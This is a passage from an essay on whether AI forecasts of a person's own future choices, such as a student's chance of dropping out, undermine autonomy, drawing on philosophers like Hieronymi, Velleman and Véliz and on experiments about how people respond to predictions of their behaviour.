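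White's explanation compares three courses of action in each case. With the secret, the best is to keep it, the second-best is to tell it when that brings some benefit, and the worst is to betray the friend for nothing. With the call, the best is to ring and be kind, the second-best is to send the email, and the worst is to ring and be cruel. White argues that someone who expects to fail may choose the second-best course only for reasons that don't also favour it over the best. Sparing her mother's feelings is an acceptable reason to send the email, because it favours the email over a cruel call but not over a kind one. Popularity isn't an acceptable reason to tell the secret now, because it also favours telling over keeping it. White calls this an *anti-opportunism constraint*, because it stops people from using their expected failings to get benefits they would otherwise have to give up.

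The rule is harder to apply to the student. Suppose she has concluded that finishing her degree would be best, but an AI tells her that she will probably drop out next year. Whether the rule lets her leave now to avoid another year's fees depends on her exact reason. If her reason is to save money, White's rule excludes it, because leaving would also save money compared with finishing. If her reason is to avoid paying for a degree that she won't get, the rule allows it, because the money would not be wasted if she finished. White would probably ask what is mainly wrong with the worst course, and wasted money is a plausible answer. But she can't apply the rule until she knows which course is best, and many people who ask for a forecast are still trying to find that out.

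Hieronymi thinks the trouble in unhappy cases is that the person is divided and cannot now count on herself to do later what she thinks best. The usual remedy is a strategy, such as a bet that makes it expensive not to write the review. If no strategy will work, Procrastinate should decline the invitation. Merely resolving harder would be irresponsible, because other people may be relying on him. Hieronymi is more sympathetic to Oedipus, who resists the prophecy that he will kill his father. His resolve never wavered, and the Fates had to deceive him. The student can't learn from a bare forecast which of the two she resembles. She needs support to keep going if similar students left because they lost heart, but a lack of resolve isn't her problem if they left because their funding ran out.

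Hieronymi also denies that planning around one's own bad decision is always bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a kind of self-deception about one's freedom. White describes another Pierre, who tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would harm his friend more. This Pierre accepts that the choice is his and tries to limit the harm. Hieronymi applies the charge of bad faith partly to people who pretend that a prediction has settled the matter for them. A student who says "the AI thinks I'm leaving" and stops attending lectures would be one of them, because she would still be deciding each morning not to go.

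A forecast of failure can also discourage precautions against it. White's example is Patty, who is trying to stop smoking but keeps a nearly full packet so that she will save $10 if she relapses. If an AI puts her chance of relapse at 80%, keeping the packet saves her $8 on average. But throwing it away would be worth more than that if it lowered her chance of relapse by one percentage point and stopping for good were worth more than $800 to her. White suspects that keeping the packet is more than an error of arithmetic, and that someone pursuing a difficult aim should put having the best chance of success ahead of limiting the losses from failure.

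### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman argues that people are sometimes free to believe any of several things about what they will do next. Fernandes illustrates his view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is drawn to both. Velleman holds that people want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them a motive to do what they expect. This motive is enough to make Tamsin do whichever of the two she believes she will do. Because she knows this, she can adopt either belief "without risk of being wrong", even if the evidence beforehand pointed the other way. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. He thinks that her decision is itself a belief of this kind, and that people mistake this freedom for an open future.

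Fernandes objects that knowing a belief would be true once adopted is not grounds for adopting it. For example, a boy gets whatever he believes Santa will bring, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. He still has no grounds for believing in advance that he will get a toy bear.

Fernandes's other objection concerns predictions made by someone else. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and believing this leads her to do so. Her belief makes itself true, as a different belief could have, so by Velleman's test she has epistemic freedom. But she formed the belief by taking her partner's word for it. Fernandes concludes that epistemic freedom can't explain why decisions in particular feel free. She finds another explanation more promising, that decisions feel free partly because people don't yet know what they will decide.

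An AI's forecast resembles the partner's prediction, but it usually comes with a number and often concerns a more distant choice. The desire to do what one expects may be enough to get Tamsin to go to bed, but it is less likely to keep a student attending lectures for months. Velleman's freedom also requires a belief that guarantees its own truth, so contrarians don't have it. Suppose that, in the group where half the students are abrupt followers, believing a forecast has the same effect as hearing it. A student who believes she will leave, but doesn't know which half she belongs to, then has only an 80% chance of being right.

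One of Velleman's examples, adapted from Anscombe, fits an AI adviser better. A doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. The doctor can therefore name any of several places and be right, so the freedom belongs to the doctor rather than the nurse. Likewise, if a student goes along with whatever the AI predicts, the freedom belongs to whoever sets the AI's forecast.

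## When following a forecast of oneself is compatible with autonomy

A student can also let a forecast influence her without handing the decision to whoever makes the forecast. Philosophers discuss this difference between influence and control as a question of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces.

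Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy into two conditions. *Competency* is the ability to reason and choose, which draws on memory, imagination, planning, self-control and control of one's emotions. Someone in a panic may lack it and choose badly, even though she knows exactly what she values. *Authenticity* means that the values behind the choice are the person's own. This condition may fail for a cult member who plans well but pursues ends that the leader gave her.

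Handing over a task doesn't necessarily make a person less autonomous overall. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who can no longer write code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant. Similarly, the student could leave the forecasting to an AI and still make the decision herself.

### Three listeners

Suppose an AI tells three students that they each have a 60% chance of leaving their course. Asha wants her degree and treats the figure as a warning. She finds out why similar students leave, applies for a bursary and arranges to see her tutor every fortnight. Beth wants her degree just as much, but she concludes that the matter is settled and stops going to lectures. Carol had no firm view about the course, but she resents being told what she will do and stays only to prove the AI wrong.

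Asha meets both conditions. She uses the number as evidence of how hard it will be to finish, and she plans for something she already wanted. If the bursary falls through and she has to leave, she will have done what the AI predicted without being any less self-governing. The same would be true if she looked into why other students leave, found their reasons convincing and left too. But she must already have wanted the degree. If she had been undecided and the college had sent her the number under the heading "at risk", she might have got the idea that leaving was bad from the heading, and her planning, however skilful, would have served the college's goal.

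Beth's values are still her own, but her reasoning fails because she stops weighing reasons. She treats a figure about many students' decisions as if it had already settled hers, which is close to what Hieronymi calls bad faith. Giving up after a forecast isn't always a failure of this kind. A student could be governing herself if she learned that 95% of people in her position leave, asked why, and judged that another year's fees would probably be wasted. She would have weighed the forecast with her other reasons.

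Carol got her goal from the AI's forecast, although she looks the most independent of the three and may be very good at planning and sticking to her plans. If the AI had predicted that she would stay, she would have left for the same reason, so anyone who knew this about her could get her to do either by predicting the opposite. Psychologists call her urge to defy the forecast reactance. It would threaten her autonomy less if she would have stayed after either forecast, because it would then only have strengthened an aim she already had.

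### Whether endorsement is enough

Perhaps all three verdicts depend on whether the student would endorse the forecast's influence on her if she saw how it worked. Asha probably would. Beth would probably be dismayed to learn that she had mistaken a statistic for her fate, and Carol might be embarrassed at how easily someone could steer her.

The question also helps reveal steering that an accuracy check would miss. Among the abrupt followers, forecasts of 30% and 80% would both come true. Suppose one of them hears 80% and decides to leave. A full explanation would have to include the facts that 30% would have been just as accurate and that she would have stayed if she had heard it. Knowing this, she would have little reason to follow the 80% forecast.

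But people can endorse an influence because they like the result. A college might tell every student that her chance of leaving is 0% because this keeps more of them enrolled. A student who graduates may be glad that it did, yet she would probably have ignored the number if she had known how the college chose it. A better test is whether the influence would still work if she understood it, and whether she would approve of it. Her approval is still needed because an influence can survive being understood without being welcome, as when Beth goes on feeling hopeless after someone has explained her mistake.

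A harder problem is that the forecast may change the values Beth judges it by. A year after dropping out, she may have come to think that degrees are a waste of time, and be grateful for the forecast. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a person must at least be able to become aware of such a change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model that was biased for or against it. Afterwards, the writers' opinions leaned in the direction of the model's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it didn't.

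Awareness is an easy test to pass, though, because Beth may know that her values changed after she heard the forecast. Asking whether she would have approved of the change beforehand is no better, since a good education also changes people in ways they wouldn't have approved of in advance. How the change happened seems more important. She has a reason for her new view if she met people without degrees whose lives she admired, but not if she merely got used to having given up.

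The philosopher Gerald Dworkin once held that autonomous people must identify with the desires they act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped this explicit requirement and held instead that they must be able, among other things, to ask whether they identify with those desires. On this weaker view, Asha doesn't need to approve of the forecast's effect on her, as long as she can question it. A forecast would most harm a student's autonomy if it made her stop asking what she wanted.

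### Choices a prediction cannot settle

For some decisions, there may be no best option for an AI to find. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, assumes that AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. Under that assumption, AI can help people make easy choices, where they can in principle rank the options, faster and more accurately. But he argues that it can't settle two other kinds of choice.

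In what he calls a *hard choice*, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin seems wrong. He follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in calling such options *on a par*. His example is a choice between becoming a doctor, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents pursuing truth. A person can *commit* to one option by making some feature of it her own reason for choosing it, or *drift* into one without doing so. An AI might mention a reason that she then adopts. But if she takes an option only because the AI recommends it, she hasn't committed to it any more than if she had tossed a coin.

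A *transformative choice* gives someone an experience she can't properly imagine beforehand, and may also change what she values. The usual example, from L. A. Paul, is becoming a parent. Villiger considers whether an AI could use a person's emails, posts and viewing habits to predict how much she would value parenthood. He argues that such data only place her in a narrower group of similar people. The AI can't infer anything from the number of baby videos she watches without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. A prediction about parenthood therefore has to rely on other people's values, since one based only on her own values would be about something else. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't determine how much weight she should give her present preferences against those she would have as a parent.

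Part of this argument doesn't apply to a forecast of which option she will take. Nobody can observe how much a degree is worth to a student on a scale shared with other students, but colleges record who leaves. An AI could therefore be well calibrated about departures without knowing whether leaving was good for anyone. But such a forecast avoids Villiger's objection only because it predicts what she will choose, rather than how much each option would be worth to her. If staying and leaving are on a par and 60% of students commit to leaving, that figure doesn't make leaving the better option. If leaving is transformative, the students who left didn't know beforehand what it would be like either, so their choices are poor evidence of what is worth choosing.

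The forecast may still help her reflect. People sometimes discover what they want when a coin toss disappoints them, and the student could learn what she wants from her reaction to hearing 60%. The danger is that she thinks the number revealed a preference she already had. Villiger raises a related worry about AI that learns from behavior. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had always preferred it, so an AI that sees only her choices may tell her she has a preference when she could have made a commitment instead.

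### Véliz's case against predicting people

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions about people are often exercises of power presented as knowledge. In the podcast interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she draws on J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them, as when an official pronounces a couple married. She thinks many predictions are "veiled commands", and even "it's going to rain tomorrow" can mean "take your umbrella". Telling a student that she is terrible and will fail is a very different act from telling her that she is brilliant and will do well, and either is likely to affect her.

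Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, the predictors are determining what people will do rather than discovering it. Her extreme case is a prisoner, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict. She accepts forecasts about populations, which public health depends on, but objects to forecasts about individuals. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about the book, she describes a job applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Other employers use much the same algorithm or data and also reject him, and his failure to find work seems to prove the rating right.

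The prison example shows that control can make people predictable, but other things can too. The woman in Hieronymi's example is certain to marry her partner because she loves him. Véliz also claims that there are no facts about the future. Martin Cohen disputes this in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), pointing out that two and two will still make four tomorrow. The dispute matters little to the student, because a probability can be calibrated whether or not there is yet a fact about what she will do.

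Véliz's point about language is harder to dismiss because it applies even to sincere predictions, which Cohen quotes her as saying can create "currents of political influence". But a prediction can influence people without dictating what they do. A forecast of rain gives someone a reason to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Asha and Beth heard the same 60%, and one went to see her tutor while the other stopped attending.

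Many of Véliz's examples also concern predictions that someone else, such as an employer or a court, acts on. Unlike a job applicant rejected because of a prediction, who has no say in what follows, a student who asks for a forecast can still decide what to do. Her position would be closer to the applicant's if the college also saw the forecast and stopped spending time on her.

Véliz advises people to ask whether a predicted future is one they want, and to defy the prediction if it isn't, which is roughly what Asha does. Her shorter advice, to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance", would turn everyone into Carol if taken literally. In Véliz's own example, Muhammad Ali predicted before his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier that it would be "no contest", which drove Frazier, who presumably already wanted to win, to fight harder and win.

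### The case that self-knowledge enlarges freedom

The opposite view is that people govern themselves better when they know what they tend to do. Someone who knows she usually gives up in November can arrange help in October. Cohen notes that even Véliz's book contains useful statistics of this kind, including one showing that most books sell almost nothing, which may help overly optimistic authors. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the related idea of "scaffolding", in which technology and the built environment can support the abilities that autonomy requires. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that people who face complex decisions without help may lose *agency*, the ability to act effectively, and that autonomy is of little use without agency.

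An experiment offers some support, though it tested imagined futures rather than accurate forecasts. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name two options in a real decision they hadn't yet made. Most then talked for several minutes to AI-generated versions of themselves thirty years older, who had supposedly lived with one of the options. A control group imagined the future without AI.

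| What participants met | Change measured | With AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self for option A | Moved to A | 7 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
| Future self for option B | Moved to B | 6 of 39 | 2 of 37 |
| Future selves for both | Moved to either | 13 of 38 | 4 of 37 |
| Both, plus a third option the AI suggested | Chose a new option | 8 of 40 | 1 of 37 |

The researchers conclude that AI can expand human choice. The last row supports this, since eight people preferred a path they hadn't listed. But the control group received no suggestion, and a vivid character argued for the new path in the participant's own cloned voice, so the experiment can't separate the value of a new idea from the effect of persuasion. The first two rows suggest that a one-sided presentation pulls people towards whatever it shows, although each difference was only about four people and wasn't statistically significant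 at the usual threshold. Participants' reported sense of agency changed no more with AI than without it, so feeling in charge may be a poor guide to how much the AI influenced them.

The study does not show whether *accurate* self-knowledge makes people freer, because nobody knows how these lives would have gone. The argument for forecasts is strongest if a forecast is still accurate after the person hears it and comes with reasons she can act on.

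### Friends, doctors and statistics

These effects may not be unique to AI. A friend who says "you'll never stick at it", a doctor who predicts that a patient will stop taking her pills, and a college that publishes its dropout rates can all influence what people do. In one of the experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, a human expert's prediction had a stronger effect than an AI's.

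Véliz thinks friends differ from AIs because they advise from experience, whereas an AI "has not lived". That may be a good reason to prefer a friend's comfort, but other differences matter more. Lived experience has little bearing on a dropout figure, since even a table of statistics can provide one.

A faulty model can mislead everyone who asks it, while a friend's bad guess affects one person. Second opinions are also less useful when they come from the same model. Suppose a student consults three advisers who judge independently, and each has a one in five chance of wrongly telling her that she is bound to fail. The chance that all three do so is less than 1%. If she instead consults three apps built on one model with the same error rate, and they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. When more than one forecast would come true if announced, a widely used provider's choice between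 them also affects more people. If a million students responded like those in the example with abrupt followers, announcing 80% instead of 30% would cause half a million more of them to leave. On the other hand, a developer with data on a million outcomes can find an error and correct it for everyone, which would be impossible if a million relatives had each given their own advice.

Personal data can make a forecast seem to reveal more about someone than it does. If Villiger is right, the data only place her in a narrower group, but a forecast given after months of private conversation may feel like a judgement of her character. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that influence is especially hard to notice or resist when it works through a person's own face, voice and values. A provider with enough data could also learn which forecasts influence which kinds of people, while a friend may know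 this about only a few people.

People may also treat an AI as an authority without good reason. Some participants in the experiments on narrowed futures treated the AI as able to predict them, although they knew nothing about its record and had no experience with it. Patients also trust doctors without checking their records, but doctors have training and can lose their licences. Trust can lead people into error if the system is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study by Vicente and Matute in which people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI made more errors than people without help, and continued to do so after the researchers removed the AI. Those who trusted the AI more made more errors.

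Cass Sunstein, who defends "nudges" that steer people's choices without removing any options, answers such worries by arguing that every choice comes in some frame, so influence is inevitable and objecting to it in general is pointless. An AI adviser could make the same argument, since even refusing to give the student a number might affect her. Koralus replies that many old cities grew without anyone designing them, and that little is gained by calling this urban planning. Friends, relatives and news stories influence the student in a similarly unplanned way, and often contradict one another. A company that answers the same question for millions of people is more like a planner, even if it doesn't intend to be.

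## Experiments that show people a prediction of their own choice

Researchers can test how people react to a prediction of their own choice by telling some of them what they are likely to choose, telling others nothing, and comparing the choices. The people who hear nothing show what would have happened anyway, and each prediction that the others hear gives one point on the response function. Three experiments come close to this design. People defied the prediction in the first and moved towards it in the second. In the third, they kept to the predicted range about as often as people who had heard nothing, but they gave less money away.

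### Choosing against a personality test

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes an experiment that Hannah and colleagues published in 1975. Participants took a personality test and then made a series of choices between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters told them that the test had predicted their remaining choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants who were told the accuracy was medium or high chose against the prediction more often than those who were told it was low.

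If the participants had only been expressing their taste in card designs, the claimed accuracy should have made no difference. The usual explanation is reactance, a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. It holds that people feel discomfort when something threatens their freedom, and act against the pressure to regain that freedom. A prediction that is probably right may seem more threatening than one that is probably wrong, because it seems to leave the person nothing to decide.

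The evidence is limited, though. The experimenters deceived participants about the prediction and its accuracy, and paid everyone the same whatever they chose. Someone who hardly cares which card she picks can defy a prediction for fun, but that is little evidence of what a student would do if defying one meant giving up a degree. The reported difference is also between strong and weak claims of accuracy, so it doesn't measure the effect of hearing a prediction compared with hearing none.

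Reactance was not a reliable finding at the time either. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a 1974 master's thesis, reused the set-up of a well-known experiment by Sensenig and Brehm, who held that people's attitudes shift away from a message that threatens their freedom. The main analysis of the thesis's first experiment did not support their claim.

### Repaying an investor

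*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) used a lending game played for money. An investor has 10 units and either keeps them or hands them all to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower chooses how much to repay. All 566 participants in the main experiment played the borrower, and each unit they kept was worth ten cents.

The participants had first filled in a questionnaire without knowing what it was for. A machine-learning model used twelve of their answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, in which case the investor gains from the deal. This report calls a prediction of more than 10 units "fair" and a prediction of 10 units or less "unfair". The model was right about 63% of the time on test data.

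One group of borrowers learned that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding whether to invest (the public condition), and another that the investor had not seen it (the private condition). Two more groups, one in each condition, heard that the prediction came from human experts. A baseline group heard no prediction, repaid 12.15 units on average, and thought an investor would expect 12.56.

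| Source of prediction, and whether the investor saw it | Repaid after fair prediction | Repaid after unfair prediction | Thought investor expected, fair | Thought investor expected, unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, seen | 13.45 | 9.13 | 13.76 | 5.79 |
| Algorithm, not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 | 13.96 | 9.14 |
| Experts, seen | 13.77 | 12.03 | 13.77 | 6.37 |
| Experts, not seen | 13.58 | 10.74 | 14.44 | 10.27 |

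In the algorithm's public condition, repayments rose by 11% after a fair prediction and fell by 25% after an unfair one, so both predictions were self-fulfilling.

The private condition is more like a student asking an AI about herself, because nobody else has seen or used the forecast. Borrowers still moved towards the prediction, by about one unit after a fair prediction and just under two after an unfair one. But these shifts are small for a game with 30 units at stake, and in the main analysis they were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The evidence that a prediction changes behaviour is much stronger when the other party has seen it.

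Bauer and Gill explain the private shift as *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first figure or suggestion they meet. A borrower who hears that he will repay little starts from a low idea of what is expected and doesn't adjust it enough. In the public condition, if the investor has seen a prediction of low repayment and invested anyway, the borrower can also tell himself that the investor doesn't much mind about getting the money back. The investor could just as well have been showing trust, but acting on that interpretation would cost the borrower money. Economists call this convenient ambiguity *moral wiggle room*.

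The borrowers' beliefs fit this explanation. After an unfair public prediction, they thought the investor expected only 5.79 units, and when Bauer and Gill controlled for these beliefs, the effect of the predictions on repayment almost disappeared. However, borrowers stated their beliefs after deciding what to repay, so some may have guessed low to justify their choice. They earned a bonus for a good guess, but any guess within five units qualified, so they could often have guessed low without losing the bonus.

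Borrowers who trusted the prediction more did not change their view of the investor's expectations any more than those who trusted it less, so believing the prediction seems to have mattered little. In the terms set out earlier, borrowers appear to have relied on the prediction without deferring to it.

### Wrong predictions and human experts

Most of the change in repayment came from borrowers whose prediction contradicted their own account of themselves. Bauer and Gill sorted borrowers into fair and unfair types by their answer to a survey question about returning favours. Fair types repaid 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 after a public prediction that they would be unfair. Unfair types repaid 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 after a public prediction that they would be fair. Predictions that matched a borrower's type had no significant effect.

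Bauer and Gill describe the clashing predictions as incorrect, but some would have matched what the person was going to do, because the survey answer correctly identified whether baseline borrowers repaid more than 10 units only 63% of the time. Matching predictions may have changed so little because someone who was already going to repay 14 units, for example, didn't have to change anything to fulfil a prediction of fair repayment.

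The self-fulfilling predictions also made the model look more accurate than it was, as Merton would have expected. Its accuracy was 19.4% higher in the public condition than in the baseline. On a finer measure, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.567 to 0.603.

Private predictions had the same effect whether they came from the algorithm or from "experts", a rule that Bauer and Gill derived from the judgements of 35 researchers. When an investor had seen an unfair prediction, however, borrowers repaid 9.13 units if it came from the algorithm and 12.03 if it came from the experts, about as much as with no prediction. Yet in both cases borrowers thought the investor expected very little.

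So borrowers had the same excuse whether the prediction came from experts or the algorithm, but they used it only with the algorithm. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers assumed investors would trust experts more, and so saw an investor's decision to ignore an expert as a greater kindness, which they felt bound to repay. Investors actually rated experts and the algorithm as about equally accurate. Bauer and Gill also suggest that people may enjoy proving a human wrong more than proving a machine wrong, which would be a selective form of defiance.

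Borrowers had to say what they would repay under each of two predictions before they found out which one the model had made. This let Bauer and Gill observe the same person's response to both, but it limits all these results, because borrowers were considering two hypothetical predictions side by side and never chose after hearing the real one.

### Giving less without leaving the range

Gorny and colleagues gave each person either no prediction or one real prediction. Their 754 participants, from the United States and Britain, played the *dictator game*, in which one player divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Everyone chose how to divide 200 points, worth £2, before learning whether they would be the giver or the receiver.

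Before choosing, participants answered questions about themselves, such as their age, income, religion and siblings. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used the answers to predict whether a person would give up to 50 points, 51 to 100 points, or more than 100. It was right 61.7% of the time in testing. Participants heard that this was about an 85% improvement over a random guess, which is true but easy to mistake for 85% accuracy. Random guessing was also a weak baseline, because about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, and always predicting that range would have been more accurate than the model.

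One group received the prediction directly, and a second was told it would receive none. In the third group, a human overseer decided whether participants would see their prediction. The overseer was one of three regular AI users who had tried the tool beforehand, two of whom approved it. Participants whom the computer matched with the overseer who did not approve it were told that the expert had not found the tool helpful and that they would not see their prediction.

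Gorny and colleagues measured defiance as the distance between each gift and the nearest edge of the predicted range. They counted a gift inside the range as zero and a gift below it as negative.

| What participants heard | Average share given | Average distance from predicted range, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% | −2.9 |
| Prediction directly from the AI | 31.5% | −4.3 |
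| Prediction approved by the overseer | 31.7% | −4.2 |
| Prediction withheld by the overseer | 29.1% | −6.9 |

People who heard the AI's prediction gave about four points less than people who heard none, a drop of more than a tenth. But the amounts they gave were not significantly further from the predicted range. The published averages imply that about 59% of people who heard nothing gave an amount in their predicted range, compared with about 63% of those who heard the AI's prediction. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and defiance would have made the second figure lower than the first.

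People gave the least when the overseer withheld the prediction from them. Gorny and colleagues suggest they were punishing the overseer for being unkind. If so, the punishment cost the stranger money, not the overseer. The group was small, about a quarter of the people in the oversight treatment, and the two standard tests disagreed on whether its distance from the range differed significantly from that of the no-prediction group. The result is a reason for caution about the other rows, because something other than the content of a prediction can lower giving in this game by at least as much.

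### Deviating in order to feel free

Gorny and colleagues had expected people to move away from their predictions, and they offer a small model of why. Let x be the share a person gives and f the forecast she hears. Her satisfaction is

u(x) − αx + v(P(free | x, f)).

The first part is what she gains from giving, and αx is what it costs her. The last part is the pleasure of believing that her choices are free. She treats her own behaviour as evidence of whether they are, because she expects free choices to differ often from the forecast and determined choices to usually match it.

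Suppose she is 50% sure that she is free. She thinks a free person would match the forecast 30% of the time, and a determined person 90% of the time. If she matches it, her confidence that she is free drops to 25%. If she doesn't, it rises to 87.5%. Without a forecast, she would have given the amount she preferred. Now she may give a little more or less than that, accepting a small sacrifice so she can hold the more comfortable belief that she is free.

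Hieronymi's happy cases show that her reasoning is poor philosophy. But people may well feel the way they do in the model, and if they do, they will be gradual contrarians, though probably mild ones.

Gorny and colleagues add that people with a stronger belief in their freedom should deviate more, but that doesn't follow in general. Someone who begins 99% sure she is free, with the same views about free and determined people, ends up 97% sure if she matches the forecast and 99.9% sure if she doesn't, so she has very little to gain by deviating. On these numbers, people in real doubt about their freedom have the most reason to deviate.

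The model also fits the results imperfectly. It doesn't explain why people would deviate downwards rather than upwards, unless one adds that giving less is also more profitable. And the forecast was a range, so someone who moves from the top of it to the bottom still fulfils the prediction and shouldn't feel any freer.

Better support comes from a questionnaire on *trait reactance*, a person's tendency to resent rules, advice and pressure. Among people who scored above the median, the average gift was 1.6 points below the predicted range when they saw no prediction and 5.2 points below it when they saw one from the AI. Among everyone else, seeing a prediction made no significant difference to how far gifts were from the range.

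This result is the experiment's closest evidence of someone like Carol, but the analysis was exploratory, and an effect that is significant in only one half of a sample may not differ between the halves. Participants also answered the questionnaire after hearing the prediction and choosing, and a person who has just gone against a prediction may be more inclined to agree that she dislikes being told what to do.

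Participants rated the prediction as more like advice when a human overseer had approved it than when it came directly from the AI (an average of 2.76 against 2.40), but the two groups gave almost the same amount.

### Why sorting people by whether the prediction came true can mislead

Gorny and colleagues also looked separately at the 460 people whose gift fell inside the predicted range and the 294 whose gift fell outside it. Hearing the prediction may change which group a person ends up in, so comparing the groups may not show whether correct and incorrect predictions have different effects.

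Take three people who all have a predicted range of 51 to 100 points. Without hearing it they would give 100, 60 and 40. Suppose that hearing it makes each of them give exactly 10 points less, so that they give 90, 50 and 30. Now sort them by whether the prediction came true:

| | Without the prediction | With the prediction | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift inside the range | 80 | 90 | +10 |
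| Average gift outside the range | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average gift overall | 66.7 | 56.7 | −10 |

Everyone became less generous, but the prediction appears to have made people more generous in the first row and to have had no effect in the second. This is because the person who would have given 60 moved from the first group to the second.

The real data show signs of the same problem. People who heard the AI's prediction gave less than those who heard none, by 5.4 points among people inside the range and 5.5 points among people outside it. Both differences are larger than the overall drop of 4.4 points, which is possible only because the share of people inside the range differed between those who heard a prediction and those who didn't.

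Gorny and colleagues suggest that a more accurate tool would have changed behaviour more, because they assume correct predictions have stronger effects. They may be right, but the split between correct and incorrect predictions can't show that, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person did after hearing it. Bauer and Gill avoided this problem by sorting borrowers by their answers to a question asked before they received any prediction. Those answers are a rough guide to what a borrower would have done without a prediction, but the prediction could not have changed them.

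### Why the two money experiments disagree

The results for borrowers and dictators may be more alike than they look. Borrowers appeared to follow their predictions and dictators to resist theirs, but the two kinds of prediction left them different amounts of room to act selfishly.

Bauer and Gill used a threshold for their predictions. A borrower who had planned to repay 12 units, and then hears that he will repay 10 or less, has to lower his repayment to 10 or less to do as predicted, which also lets him keep more money. In the dictator game, the predictions were ranges. Someone who had planned to give 100 points, and then hears that she will give between 51 and 100, can cut her gift almost in half and still be within the range. The same wish to keep a bit more money would therefore look like obedience to the prediction in the first game and like a fall in generosity in the second.

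That can't be the full explanation, because fair predictions made borrowers repay more. The investor's expectations probably matter here. The investor has taken a risk on the borrower, who may feel he owes something in return, and a fair prediction raises his idea of how much. The stranger in the dictator game has done nothing for the dictator and has no decision to make. Gorny and colleagues asked participants what they thought others gave and which gifts society would find appropriate, and the answers did not differ significantly between treatments. So the dictators' predictions do not seem to have worked by changing participants' sense of what was normal.

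The order of events could also explain some of the gap. Asking a borrower what he would do under each of two opposite predictions invites him to give two different answers. He is also unlikely to feel cornered by a prediction when he can see its opposite. Both effects would make people seem more compliant than they would be after hearing a single prediction. The dictators heard only one, so reactance would have been more likely to appear.

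The moral excuse accounts well for what borrowers did after an investor ignored the algorithm. It may apply to dictators too, if hearing "between 51 and 100" makes 51 sound like a respectable gift. But borrowers had much the same excuse when an investor ignored the experts, and they didn't use it. People seem to use an excuse only when they attribute certain motives to the other person.

Belief in the prediction is a less promising explanation for why unfair predictions changed the behaviour of Bauer and Gill's borrowers more than fair ones did. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that people generally found made-up AI predictions of their behaviour convincing, and rated them about two thirds of a point more valid than astrological ones on a seven-point scale. They were less inclined to accept negative predictions. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024),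 which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants played an investment game and then read, at random, either that they were rational investors who would earn higher returns or that they were impulsive ones who would earn less. The predictions came after the game, so they could not affect how anyone played. But if people find unflattering predictions harder to believe, belief is unlikely to be the reason the unfair predictions had the larger effect.

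One experiment could test several of these explanations, because they imply different results. Researchers would show each person a single prediction with randomly chosen content, phrase it as a range for some people and a threshold for others, and tell only some of them that the other player had seen it. Gorny and colleagues could not separate the effect of a prediction's content from the effect of receiving any prediction, because each participant could receive only the one the model had made for them.

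### When doing better is in one's own interest

In both money experiments, the selfish choice also paid the most. The student, by contrast, is deciding what to do with her own life. If she wants her degree, a warning gives her a reason to work for it rather than an excuse not to.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. A FICO score is a number that lenders use to judge how likely someone is to repay. Borrowers who received messages saying they could look up their own score made fewer late payments and ended up with higher scores. They were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so the messages may have worked by correcting undue optimism.

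If that explanation is right, people who learned that they looked less reliable than they had thought became more reliable, whereas Bauer and Gill's borrowers became less reliable after an unfair prediction. But paying late harms a borrower in the loan study through fees and a worse score, while borrowers in the laboratory kept whatever they didn't repay. The comparison is also loose because a credit score doesn't predict a late payment in a particular month, and a regular email about a loan is a reminder to pay it, whatever the score.

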